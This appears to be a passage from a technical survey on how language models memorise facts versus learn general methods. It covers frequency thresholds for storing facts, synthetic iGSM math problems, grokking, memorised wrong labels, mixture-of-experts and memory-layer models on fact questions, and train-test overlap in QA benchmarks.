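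Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, 20 per cent of them from biographies, so that each person appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy was still near zero. By contrast, in Part 3.3, 1,000 exposures were enough to undo most of the damage from unlearnable filler.

If each person carries around 50 bits, as in bioS, 320,000 biographies contain 16 million bits. A model of this size could store roughly 140 million bits if it trained only on biographies, so a lack of room for them can't be the reason on its own. Web text must therefore have been a better use of the parameters.

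### What one more bit is worth

Gu and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about an ideal learner that can store M bits and uses them to make its average loss as low as possible. They compare it to packing a knapsack, where each item has a value and takes up space. Suppose biographies make up a share r of the data, and a given fact comes up in a fraction p of the predictions within them. Storing one bit of that fact lowers the overall loss by r × p. The alternative is to spend the bit on web text, where they assume that the loss follows the usual pattern for larger models:

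web loss = C + A / M^α

C is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A and α are constants. The slope of this curve gives the value of one more bit, so storing the fact is worthwhile only if

r × p > (1 − r) × α × A / M^(α+1)

The right-hand side falls as M grows, because a larger model has already stored the most valuable patterns in web text and those that remain are less valuable. All the biographies in the experiment are equally frequent, so they become worth storing at the same model size, and accuracy jumps there. When the dataset contains only biographies, the model has nothing more valuable to store, and its knowledge grows smoothly with its size.

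When r is small, the condition gives a minimum frequency for each fact in the whole training mixture:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

To test this, they divided 10,000 people into 100 groups with very different frequencies and made the biographies 1 per cent of the data. For each model size, they found the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80 per cent. Losses on web text gave α ≈ 0.283, so the predicted exponent was 1.283, and the measured exponent was 1.152. With the predicted exponent, a model ten times as large should learn facts that are 19 times rarer. With the measured exponent, the figure is 14 times. The fairly close agreement is more impressive because the theorem does not cover how training finds the best allocation.

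### Fewer facts, or shorter ones

In the 410-million-parameter model, raising the share of biographies to 30 per cent left accuracy on the 1.28 million people near zero and lowered the average score on general tests by 2.09 points.

Gu and colleagues also tried removing some of the people from the training data instead. Biographies kept the same share of the mixture, so the model saw each remaining person more often. Keeping a random quarter of the people raised accuracy to 23.5 per cent, and keeping 56.25 per cent raised it to 39.8 per cent. At 62.5 per cent, each person again appeared too rarely, and accuracy fell back to almost nothing. These figures appear to include the people left out, so the model trained on a quarter of the biographies must have learned nearly all of them. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026), a study of why models invent facts, describes related work in which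 Ye and colleagues found that pruning training data improves the use of limited memory.

Their other remedy keeps every person in the dataset but adds very short versions of the facts, such as a line with just a name, birth date and occupation. A fact that takes fewer tokens can appear more often within the same share of the training mixture. On real Wikipedia biographies, adding short versions equal to 30 per cent of the original text multiplied the number of facts learned by 20, while keeping a random half of the biographies multiplied it by 4.

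### The same facts as biographies and as questions

Adding another format can also backfire. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) study what happens when a model fails to connect different presentations of the same information. For one experiment, they invented 15,000 people and wrote every fact in two formats, as part of a biography and as a question with its answer, using ten phrasings for each. They trained 35-million-parameter models in three ways and averaged the results over three random starts.

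| Training data | Facts recalled when completing a biography |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Both formats, with a separate vocabulary for each | 51.5% |
| Both formats, with one shared vocabulary | 18.8% |

With separate vocabularies, "Princeton" in a biography and "Princeton" in a question were unrelated tokens, so the model could not connect the formats through their words. It still did much better than a model trained ordinarily with shared words, even though both saw the same facts in the same two formats. The formats must have interfered with each other in the model with shared words.

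Both models trained on the two formats answered nearly all the questions correctly, so they had stored the facts. But the model with the shared vocabulary mostly failed to supply them in a biography. Howe and Wingate attribute this to competition between the formats for limited capacity, which the less ambiguous format wins.

The capacity part of this explanation is doubtful. Unless these people had far more attributes than those in bioS, their facts come to less than a million bits, while 35 million parameters should hold about 70 million bits. Even the model trained only on biographies, with about 5,780 exposures per fact, failed to recall a sixth of the facts. Interference during training seems a more likely cause than lack of capacity. This interference may not be permanent, since in Part 3.1 the models that learned answers to questions went on to learn the same people's biographies.

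Howe and Wingate's experiments on web text make a stronger case that models duplicate what they could share. They encoded the same kind of text in several separate vocabularies. With eight vocabularies, a model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to reach a given loss. The slowdown disappeared when corresponding tokens started training with identical vectors, so a model of the same design can share the structure, but ordinary training doesn't find how. In a smaller model with two vocabularies, Russian text in the second one held back learning English, while random tokens did not. This agrees with the results on filler, because random tokens in their own vocabulary are easy to recognise and contain almost nothing to store.

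Short versions helped in the Wikipedia experiment, which suggests that a second format can still help when facts would otherwise appear too rarely for the model to store them. Howe and Wingate's facts were already very frequent, so extra exposures could add little. Howe and Wingate also used small models, and they leave open whether the problem disappears in larger ones.

### Real facts do not all appear at once

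Facts in real text differ in frequency and in how hard they are to learn. Gu and colleagues expect each fact to have its own threshold. A growing model would pass these thresholds one after another, so its average score on a mixed collection such as Wikipedia may rise smoothly, even if it learns each fact suddenly. The relevant frequency is a fact's total across the training data, so Wikipedia's tiny share matters less for facts that are common across the web than for those found almost nowhere else.

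Evidence from released models is consistent with this but can't establish it. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) tested recall of bibliographic records and found a transition in recall between 90 and 1,248 citations, though results varied widely between papers in that range. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy in a model with public training data rose with the frequency of an entity, and also with the frequency of the name used for it. But frequent entities differ from rare ones in other ways. As *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) acknowledges, showing that frequency is the cause would require training runs that vary it independently of model size.

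Because of these thresholds, a small model may gain nothing from a source that a large one would learn well. Developers who test data mixtures on small models to save money would then wrongly drop that source.

### Source markers in real training

Developers can add markers easily, because web datasets usually record where each page came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the domain name in front of every document for the first 90 per cent of training and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 per cent on ten tests, against 55.7 per cent for one trained without markers. Without markers, a model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average. The final stage without markers matters, because a model trained only on marked text scored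 50.3 per cent when tested without them.

Random codes worked as well as the domain names, so a label can work without being a meaningful word like "wikipedia", provided it shows which documents belong together, as the arbitrary token did in Part 3.3. Gao and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model may learn to favour useful sources, or that it may just organise the data better, regardless of the sources' quality.

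The gain depends on the training setup and the prompt. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and could not reproduce it with the same two-stage method, though they used different data and a different test suite. The method averaged 46.7 per cent, the same as ordinary training. When they instead used full web addresses and mixed in 10 per cent unmarked text throughout training, the average rose to 47.8 per cent with five worked examples in the prompt. Without examples, the difference was only 0.2 points. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, saw the same pattern with artificial grammars, where markers helped only when the prompt was long enough to reveal the hidden source.

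Labels for quality or topic did not speed up training in Fan and colleagues' experiments. This is a little surprising if markers help by identifying good text, but the labels came from classifiers that read the documents, so a model could perhaps infer much the same information from the text.

A gain of about one point is much smaller than the tenfold improvement in Part 3.3, which is unsurprising. A Wikipedia article is usually recognisable from its first sentence, so an explicit marker adds little, and most web text doesn't perfectly imitate the useful text. The averages also mix common sense and reasoning with knowledge, so they don't show how many more facts the models stored.

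Some developers use markers anyway. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model trained with tags for the type, language, domain and source of each text. Markers may be most useful for facts where the right answer depends on the source. *MAPLE* (2026) added web addresses and locations to news articles and reports a modest but consistent benefit for questions whose answers vary by place. It suggests that publication dates could similarly help with questions such as who the president is.

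## Generated mathematics problems: recall or a learned method

A model can answer Betty's wallet problem by recalling the answer or by working it out, and generated problems let researchers distinguish the two. If a program can produce far more kinds of problem than a model could store, and the kinds used for testing never appear in training, a model that solves the test problems cannot have recalled whole solutions. Researchers can also measure recall directly by attaching wrong answers to some training problems, because a sound method would not reproduce those errors.

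### Building a problem from a graph

In Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and colleagues describe iGSM, a program that generates word problems with the same kind of structure as Betty's wallet. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, repeated part of the work and give a small example, which runs roughly as follows:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
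- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- How many organs does a salt marsh have?

All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. This keeps the numbers small. The solution takes five operations:

1. Ilea per manatee: 18.
2. Manatees per salt marsh: 3 + 18 = 21.
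3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21.
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16.
5. Organs per salt marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14.

The information about walruses is irrelevant. No sentence gives the number of organs per manatee, so the model has to know that ilea and salivary glands are organs, and it can learn this only from seeing many problems.

To build such a problem, the program picks some habitats, animals and organs and sets which can contain which. Each link is a quantity, such as manatees per salt marsh. The program then draws a graph with arrows showing which quantities depend on which, with no loops, and adjusts it until the answer takes the intended number of operations. Next it adds quantities that the answer doesn't need, writes one sentence for each quantity and shuffles the sentences. The solutions in the training data contain only the necessary steps, ordered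 so that each quantity is calculated after the ones it depends on.

### Problems longer than any in training

A solution template is a solution with the numbers and the names of things removed. Allen-Zhu and colleagues estimate that problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion templates, and that a harder version with 21 operations has at least 90 trillion. Their main model has 124 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store about 250 million bits, or less than a twentieth of a bit for each of the 7 billion templates. The test also used only templates that never occurred in training.

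Models trained on problems with up to 15 operations then had to solve longer ones. The table gives the percentage solved in the original experiment and in the repetition by Puduppully and colleagues. A solution is fully correct only if every step uses the right quantities.

| Operations | Original, fully correct | Repetition, fully correct | Repetition, right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
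| 20 | 91.8 | 77.0 | 83.3 |
| 21 | 87.9 | 68.1 | 77.8 |
| 23 | 76.8 | 39.7 | 58.0 |

The repetition used the same recipe as the original but did much worse on long problems, and doubling the training hardly helped at 23 operations. Results also varied between runs. A second run answered only 47.3 per cent of the longest problems correctly, although always answering 0 would be right only about 15 per cent of the time. No training solution was as long as these, so the models must have learned a method that extends beyond the training problems, though less reliably than the original figures suggest. They may well recall smaller results along the way, because addition modulo 23 has only 529 possible sums.

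A right answer is weaker evidence of the right method when the problem is long. At 23 operations, 31.6 per cent of the right answers in the repetition came with an invalid solution. About half of these solutions had no errors in format or arithmetic but used a wrong quantity. Most of the wrong quantities did not change the answer because they happened to equal the right one, or because a later step multiplied the error by zero. In the manatee problem, for example, a model could add the number of manatees to the ilea instead of the salivary glands and still get 16, since both numbers are 21.

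The method is harder to learn when these problems are a tiny part of the training data. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) put 500,000 iGSM problems with up to 10 operations into a training run of 210 billion tokens, or 0.09 per cent of the text. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 99.6 per cent of one-step problems, 51.5 per cent of five-step problems and 9.1 per cent of ten-step problems. At 11 steps it scored 7.2 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent for a similar model that had not trained on iGSM and 4.3 per cent for guessing, so the gain on longer problems was real but very small. A model with 179 million parameters did poorly even on the easiest problems, although a smaller model can master iGSM when it trains on nothing else.

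### What the model has worked out before it starts writing

To see whether a model plans its solution, Allen-Zhu and colleagues used a probe much like the ones for the invented biographies. They gave the model a problem followed by the name of one quantity, and trained the probe to answer one of six questions about that quantity:

- Is the quantity necessary for the answer?
- Does it depend on a given other quantity?
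- Has the solution already computed it?
- What is its value?
- Could the next step compute it?
- Could the next step compute it, and is it necessary?

Before the model had written any of the solution, the probe identified the necessary quantities with 99.8 per cent accuracy on problems with 15 operations and 94.7 per cent on problems with 23. It also identified which quantities depended on which before the model was given the question. It was about 99 per cent accurate on both dependent and independent pairs, so its accuracy did not come from always answering "no", which would be correct for about 83 per cent of pairs. The model had therefore computed relationships that the training solutions never required.

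A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. The model's mistakes are some evidence that it does. When the researchers changed the question at the end of a problem, the model sometimes computed quantities that the new question didn't need. In problems of 15 to 23 operations, the probe had wrongly marked between half and two thirds of these quantities as necessary, compared with an error rate of 4 to 7 per cent across all quantities.

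Allen-Zhu and colleagues also took the model's short solutions as a sign of planning, since it almost never computed anything unnecessary. Puduppully and colleagues object that the training solutions were equally short. When they trained a model on solutions that computed every quantity, only 40 per cent of its solutions to 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9 per cent for the standard model. Another problem is that the question in training always concerns the last quantity in the chain, such as organs per salt marsh, so a model that only works towards the end of the chain would appear to select what the question needs.

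The researchers tested this by asking for a quantity earlier in the original chain, such as the number of salivary glands. In 20-operation problems with many irrelevant sentences, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 1.3 to 9.6 per cent. Most of the extra steps led towards the end of the original chain. The model therefore selects steps partly out of habit from training, but about 90 per cent of the correct solutions still had no unnecessary steps, which is hard to explain if the model always works towards the end of the chain.

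Working out which quantities are necessary seems to take many layers. After training on problems with up to 21 operations, a model with 20 narrow layers solved 87 per cent of problems with 32 operations, while one with four wide layers and about twice as many parameters solved 27 per cent. By contrast, a model's shape hardly affected how many facts it could store in Part 3.3. In the deep model, early layers identified necessary quantities close to the one in the question, and later layers identified more distant ones. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that a model could need fewer layers if its training solutions included this planning as written steps.

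### Learning wrong sums

iGSM is designed to prevent recall of whole solutions. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, instead made recall necessary for part of the training data. They trained a four-layer model on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers and gave 5 per cent of them a random wrong answer that differed from the right one in every digit. For example, 3012 + 2473 might have the label 7143 instead of 5485. A model can produce 7143 only by memorising it.

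They tracked four accuracies, based on the first digit of the answer:

| Sums | Answer that counts as correct | By step 4,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sums with right labels | Right sum | near 100% | near 100% |
| Unseen sums | Right sum | near 100% | near 100% |
| Training sums with wrong labels | Right sum (5485) | near 100% | near 0% |
| Training sums with wrong labels | Wrong label (7143) | near 0% | near 100% |

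By step 4,000, after about 200 passes through the data, the model had seen only the wrong label for 3012 + 2473, but it still gave the right sum. It began to recall the wrong labels only after step 5,000. At the end of training, it matched nearly all its training labels and solved nearly all the new sums, so the generalisation gap was close to zero even though the model had memorised 2,000 wrong answers. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a model has memorised nothing.

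The model still calculated the right sum even when it gave the wrong one. Du and colleagues decoded the vector after each layer as if it were the model's final output. One layer before the last, this gave the right first digit for about half of the wrongly labelled sums and the memorised digit for about a tenth. In the last layer, the memorised digit replaced the right one almost every time. When they supplied the right first digit, the model almost always completed the sum correctly.

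Memorising a wrong answer required only small changes to the network. For 3536 + 4028, which was labelled 6108 instead of 7564, the most influential neuron's activity fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 afterwards, while its response to other sums stayed broadly the same. Restoring the earlier activity in the later layers sharply reduced recall of the wrong labels without harming the model's performance on new sums.

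A second task suggests that recall can depend on the learned method. The model had to answer questions such as who is the crush of Adam's mentor, which requires first finding the mentor, Drew. Some of the training answers were again wrong. Removing the information about Drew from the model's internal vectors made it worse at recalling the wrong answers, though it wouldn't need that information if it had simply stored each question with its wrong answer.

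These models were small and answered without writing out steps. The share of wrong labels was also low, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that generalisation eventually collapses as that share increases.

### Do larger models just memorise?

A larger model has more room to memorise, so it might rely less on a method. Barron and White (2025) tested this in *Too Big to Think* with two very small datasets. One contained every addition and subtraction of two single-digit numbers, except the four that combine 5 and 7. The other listed 50 capital cities. They trained models separately on each dataset and tested each of the four missing calculations ten times.

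| Parameters (arithmetic model) | Missing calculations correct | Capitals recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% |

None of the models trained on both datasets together got any of the missing calculations right. The smallest model also lost most of its ability to do the other calculations.

This is weak evidence that small models learn arithmetic and large ones don't. The test has only four different calculations, and the table gives each model's best result during training, chosen using a score that includes those four. The smallest model had not learned a general method either. On new calculations with numbers up to 19, it got no additions right and only 4.75 per cent of subtractions.

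The dataset probably matters more than the size of the model. A model trained on only 196 calculations, repeated thousands of times, can reach a very low training loss by memorising them. iGSM produces new problems throughout training, so memorising old ones is of little use. In the experiment by Bordt and Pawelczyk, larger models solved more of the new problems. A larger model may also be better at both generalising and memorising. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that, among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the larger ones generally did better on test problems after fine-tuning, but their test perplexity rose faster when training went on too long.

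### Grokking: memorising first, generalising later

In some experiments, the model gets nearly all its training examples right long before it does well on new ones, which is the reverse of the order in the addition experiment. Power and colleagues described this delayed generalisation, known as grokking, in 2022.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, studied how it depends on size. Their two-layer models learned division modulo a prime number p. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10 leaves a remainder of 3. There are p × (p − 1) such divisions, and the models trained on half of them. Memorising the answers as if they were random would take

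½ × p × (p − 1) × log₂(p + 2) bits

For p = 113, this is about 43,000 bits. The models could store about 0.785 bits of random labels per parameter, so roughly 55,000 parameters should be enough to memorise that much. But somewhat larger models still generalised without first memorising, so having enough capacity to memorise is not what starts grokking.

Their explanation is that a model does whichever it can do faster. They measured how many passes through the data a model needed to learn random answers with the same number of bits, and how many it needed to solve unseen divisions. The results roughly fit two formulas:

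passes to memorise ≈ 2.94 × e^(15.5 × f)

passes to generalise ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

Here P is the number of parameters and f is the share of the model's capacity that the data would fill. For p = 113, a model with 200,000 parameters should need about 210 passes to memorise and 120 to generalise, so it should generalise without memorising first. With 400,000 parameters, it should need about 25 passes to memorise and 60 to generalise, so it should grok, meaning that it memorises first and generalises later.

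Across ten primes, the model size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which every run began to grok, though grokking began in models about 32 per cent smaller. The measured time to generalise may include some time spent memorising, and the formulas need refitting for other training settings.

The formulas also predict that no model of any size will consistently grok when p is above about 168, because a larger prime gives more divisions to memorise and shortens the fitted time to generalise. The predicted limit was too low. Some models consistently grokked at 173, 181 and 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199. By the same reasoning, one would not expect grokking on iGSM, where the supply of training problems never runs out.

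### What these problems leave out

Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed their problems to avoid two difficulties of ordinary word problems. The problems require no common sense, such as knowing that a candle gets shorter as it burns, and no arithmetic with large numbers, because they use remainders modulo 23. Their sentences also follow a few fixed patterns, whereas a real problem can describe the same relationship in many ways.

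Other differences matter more for harder mathematics. Every iGSM problem gives enough information to compute the answer, and the same general procedure solves all of them. A competition problem may require a student to choose between algebra and geometry, introduce a quantity it never mentions, or prove that something is impossible. Harder problems also require more stored knowledge. A model needs to remember that an ileum is an organ to solve the manatee problem, but for a harder problem it may need to remember a theorem and recognise that it applies.

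## Training on Wikipedia and testing with fact questions

Jelassi and colleagues tested whether experts help a model store real facts as well as invented ones. They trained dense models and mixtures of experts on the same text, about a fifth of it from Wikipedia, and asked them factual questions. If stored knowledge depends on total parameters, as the counting argument suggests, a mixture should do as well as a dense model with the same total number of parameters.

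### Phone books and shortest paths

The first experiments used two artificial tasks. In the phone-book task, a model trains on up to 3 million pairs of a five-letter name and an eight-digit number. It then gets 1,000 of those names and must produce every digit of each number. The score is the size of the largest book on which the model is more than 90 per cent accurate. This score rose with the total number of parameters, even when few of them were active. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many active parameters.

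The measurement is coarse because they tried only seven sizes of book, such as 1.5, 2 and 2.5 million entries. A mixture that stored 1.3 times less than a dense model, as in Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, could easily get the same score. But the tenfold loss that Part 4.1 reports at 100 exposures would have been obvious. The phone-book models made at most 15 passes through the data, so a low number of exposures can't fully explain that loss. The phone number also comes straight after the name in both training and testing, which makes the task closer to reciting than to knowledge extraction.

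In the other task, the model reads the edges of a graph with 50 vertices and has to write out a shortest path between two of them. The models trained on a million graphs and were tested on 1,000 new ones. Adding experts didn't consistently improve accuracy, which instead rose with the number of active parameters. All the models had 12 layers and every mixture used two experts per token, so the number of active parameters depended only on the width of the vectors. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more computation from the effect of greater width, which is the bottleneck in the path theorem.

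### A training mixture rich in Wikipedia

The main experiment used models with 20 layers and up to about 2.1 billion parameters. Most of the mixtures had 8 to 64 experts. One very narrow mixture had 256, which gave it roughly as many parameters as a dense model eight times as wide. Again, each token went to two experts. Every model trained on about 63 billion tokens from this mixture of sources:

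| Source | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-edu (web pages selected for educational content) | 37 |
| Cosmopedia (textbooks, stories and articles written by a language model) | 14 |
| Wikipedia, read three times | 12 |
| Training sets of 13 benchmarks, three copies of each | 1 |

Wikipedia makes up about 19 per cent of the training data, far more than usual, which gives small models a better chance of passing the thresholds that Gu and colleagues found. However, if Wikipedia states a fact only once, the models see it just three times from Wikipedia, far fewer than the 100 or 1,000 exposures in Part 3.3. These models probably learned facts that many pages repeat.

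### Five sets of questions

| Question set | Origin of the questions |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia websites |
| Natural Questions | Search-engine queries with short answers in Wikipedia articles |
| WebQuestions | Search-engine queries with answers in Freebase, a database of facts |
| HotpotQA | Questions written to need facts from two Wikipedia articles |
| ComplexWebQuestions | Simpler web questions, combined or given extra conditions |

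Many of the questions correspond to triples of name, attribute and value, like those in the invented biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li give the examples (It Happened One Night, director, Frank Capra) from TriviaQA and (Teton Dam, collapse date, 06/05/1976) from Natural Questions.

Scoring starts by normalising the model's answer and the accepted answers, which means removing capital letters, punctuation and articles such as "the". An exact-match score then requires the two to be identical. Jelassi and colleagues report F1, which gives partial credit for shared words:

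F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the accepted answer, and recall is the share of the accepted answer's words that the model produced. If the accepted answer is "Hodgenville" and the model writes "Hodgenville, Kentucky", precision is 0.5, recall is 1, F1 is 0.67 and the exact-match score is 0.

The sets also differ in how many forms of an answer they accept. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, count an average of 13.7 per question in TriviaQA, but only 1.2 in Natural Questions. A model that scores higher on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions therefore doesn't necessarily know more trivia than answers to search queries. Some accepted answers are also out of date. Another of Allen-Zhu and Li's examples from TriviaQA gives Sudan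 as the largest country in Africa, which stopped being true when South Sudan became independent in 2011. A model that gave the current answer, Algeria, would get no credit.

### Facts follow total parameters, common sense does not

Jelassi and colleagues plotted the average score on the five sets against total parameters. The curves for dense models and for mixtures of different widths roughly coincided, so a mixture could answer about as many questions as a dense model of the same total size, with far less computation per token. The parameter counts leave out the embedding table, which grows in proportion to the model's width. Since the dense models were wider than mixtures of the same size, including the table would make the mixtures look slightly better.

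On nine tests of common sense, however, the mixtures did worse than dense models with the same total parameters, and making a model wider helped more than adding experts. The tests included HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, and WinoGrande, where it works out which of two things a sentence refers to.

This comparison puts the mixtures at a disadvantage, because every model trained on the same number of tokens, so a dense model used much more computation than a mixture of the same total size. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) reports that a carefully designed mixture can beat a dense model when both have the same total parameters and training computation. The mixtures' deficit in common sense may therefore come from their smaller training computation rather than from the experts themselves. *Optimal Sparsity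 of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that more parameters help with memorisation, while reasoning also depends on active computation and data per parameter.

Looped models provide the opposite check, because looping adds computation without adding parameters. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compared looped models with an ordinary model that had more parameters. On closed-book questions, the looped models did worse by about as much as their higher perplexity would suggest. They did much better than their perplexity would suggest on mathematics problems and on questions whose answers were in a supplied passage.

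### Comparing models at the same perplexity

A mixture might answer more questions than a dense model with the same number of active parameters just because it predicts text better in general. Jelassi and colleagues therefore also compared models with the same validation perplexity, measured on 5,000 sequences held out from the training data. At equal perplexity, the mixtures did better than the dense models on the fact questions and about as well on common sense and mathematics.

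Two models can have the same overall perplexity even if one predicts facts better. Suppose that one token in ten states a fact and that both models have an average loss of 2.5. The first has a loss of 4.0 on the fact tokens and 2.33 on the rest, while the second has 3.1 and 2.43. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct fact tokens is then 1.8 per cent for the first model and 4.5 per cent for the second, while the second model's predictions of the other tokens are only slightly worse.

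Jelassi and colleagues compare mixture-of-experts models with dense models at the same perplexity, and their results show that the mixtures' advantage on facts is more than a side effect of better prediction. They conclude that mixtures "prioritize" memorisation over other abilities. The simpler explanation is that mixtures have more room for facts, because they need more total parameters than dense models to reach the same perplexity. The comparison can't show that mixtures memorise more facts than their size alone would predict.

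*Switch Transformers* (2021) reported a similar result earlier. Mixtures did better than dense models of equal perplexity on TriviaQA, while dense models often did better on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that larger models do better on later tasks than smaller ones with the same loss. If size were the only reason for the mixtures' advantage, one would expect them to do better on common sense as well.

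In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained mixtures in which up to 98 per cent of the experts were inactive. They found that "world knowledge" scores depended on the training loss, whatever the share of inactive experts. This seems to contradict the finding on facts, but the tests they list under "world knowledge" include none of the five closed-book sets. They are TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Jelassi and colleagues count ARC as common sense, so the two results largely agree on it. Abnar and colleagues also found that at equal loss, models with more inactive experts did worse at reading comprehension, where the model has to find and use facts given in the passage.

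### How large a difference the scores could hide

Two models with matching scores may still store different numbers of bits. Between the two Llama models that Allen-Zhu and Li cite, a tenfold increase in size added about 15 points. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of size, a model with 1.3 times less capacity would score only about 1.7 points lower. On TriviaQA, the small dense models described below gained about 25 points from a tenfold increase, which would make the difference about 3 points.

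A difference of this size could easily go unnoticed when the curves only roughly coincide. The results on real facts are therefore compatible with the 1.3- to 1.5-fold loss reported in Part 3.3 for mixtures on invented biographies. They are hard to reconcile with a tenfold loss, which should produce a difference of 15 points or more.

Equal scores are easier to interpret than a ratio of scores. If two models answer the same share of the same questions correctly, they probably store similar amounts of information about the things people ask about, however accuracy relates to the number of bits stored. The scores give little evidence about facts that nobody asks about, which make up most of Wikipedia.

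Many questions in HotpotQA and ComplexWebQuestions take two steps, and Dai and colleagues found that a model may know both facts and still be unable to combine them. Low scores on these two sets can therefore reflect poor reasoning rather than missing knowledge. Averaging all five sets combines the two abilities that the experiment is meant to separate. If experts help less with reasoning, the average may somewhat understate the mixtures' advantage on single facts.

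### Test questions with near-copies in the training data

The benchmark training sets in the mixture are a more serious problem. Jelassi and colleagues included them to familiarise the models with the tasks, citing the mixed training in Part 3.1. The training and test questions in Part 3.1 were about different people, but the question sets based on real facts are not separated as cleanly.

Lewis and colleagues measured the overlap in three of the five sets. They took 1,000 test questions from each, looked up training questions with similar answers, and had three experts decide whether any of them meant the same as the test question. Between 27.5 and 33.6 per cent of the test questions had a match. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" matches the training question "who does max voice in a goofy movie". In a sample of 100 matching pairs, 81 differed by only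 one or two words.

They then split the scores of several systems by overlap. The table gives exact-match percentages on Natural Questions for two language models fine-tuned on the training questions, and for a simple program that copies the answer to the most similar training question.

| Test questions | Share of the test | T5 (11 billion parameters) | BART (a much smaller model) | Copying program |
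|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question in training | 32.5 | 77.2 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| New question, answer seen in training | about 31 | 22.2 | 10.2 | 7.0 |
| Answer never seen in training | 36.4 | 9.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| All | 100 | 36.6 | 26.5 | 26.7 |

The copying program did as well as BART, although it uses only the training questions. Repeated questions contributed about 25 of T5's 36.6 points. The gap between 77.2 and 9.4 per cent exaggerates the role of memorised questions, because answers that never occur in training tend to be rarer and harder. Even so, T5 correctly answered only about 15 per cent of the questions that were not repeated.

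Something similar may have happened in the experiment with experts. Roughly a third of the test questions in these three sets would have had a near-copy, with its answer, in the training mixture, and every training question appeared three times. ComplexWebQuestions could add to the overlap, because it extends questions from a version of WebQuestions. Lewis and colleagues did not examine ComplexWebQuestions or HotpotQA.

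Natural Questions and TriviaQA have about 158,000 training questions between them. If each answer is one of a million possible names, it takes 20 bits to store, so all the answers take about 3 million bits. Even a model with 100 million parameters should have enough space for them, but a larger model may well memorise more of them from only three exposures. Some of the rise in accuracy with total parameters could therefore come from recalling training questions and answers rather than from extracting facts from Wikipedia.

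This weakens the claim that the models learned these facts from ordinary text, but not the claim that experts help models memorise, since it would still be a kind of memorisation. Scoring the same models separately on questions with and without a counterpart in training would show how much this matters. Lewis and colleagues have published the labels needed to do this for three of the sets.

### Memory tables instead of experts

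Several newer designs add parameters in the form of a large table that the model looks things up in. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced up to three of a model's MLPs with a shared table of keys and values, all learned in training. The lookup works as follows:

1. The layer turns the current token's vector into a query.
2. It splits the query in two and compares each half with its own list of 1,024 half-keys.
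3. Every pair of half-keys points to one entry, so the two short lists cover about a million entries.
4. The layer takes the values of the best-matching entries and adds them up, giving more weight to closer matches.

Each token uses only a few entries, so a bigger table adds parameters but hardly any computation. All the models in the results table except Llama 2 were trained on a trillion tokens. The scores are exact match for Natural Questions and F1 for the other two sets.

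| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.13 billion | 0.9 | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| The same with experts | 0.98 billion | 2.5 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Dense | 0.72 billion | 3.8 | 24.9 | 12.9 |
| Dense | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 | 13.9 |
| The same with experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 | 15.2 |
| The same with a memory table | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 | 16.7 |
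| The same with a huge memory table | 139 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 | 20.5 |
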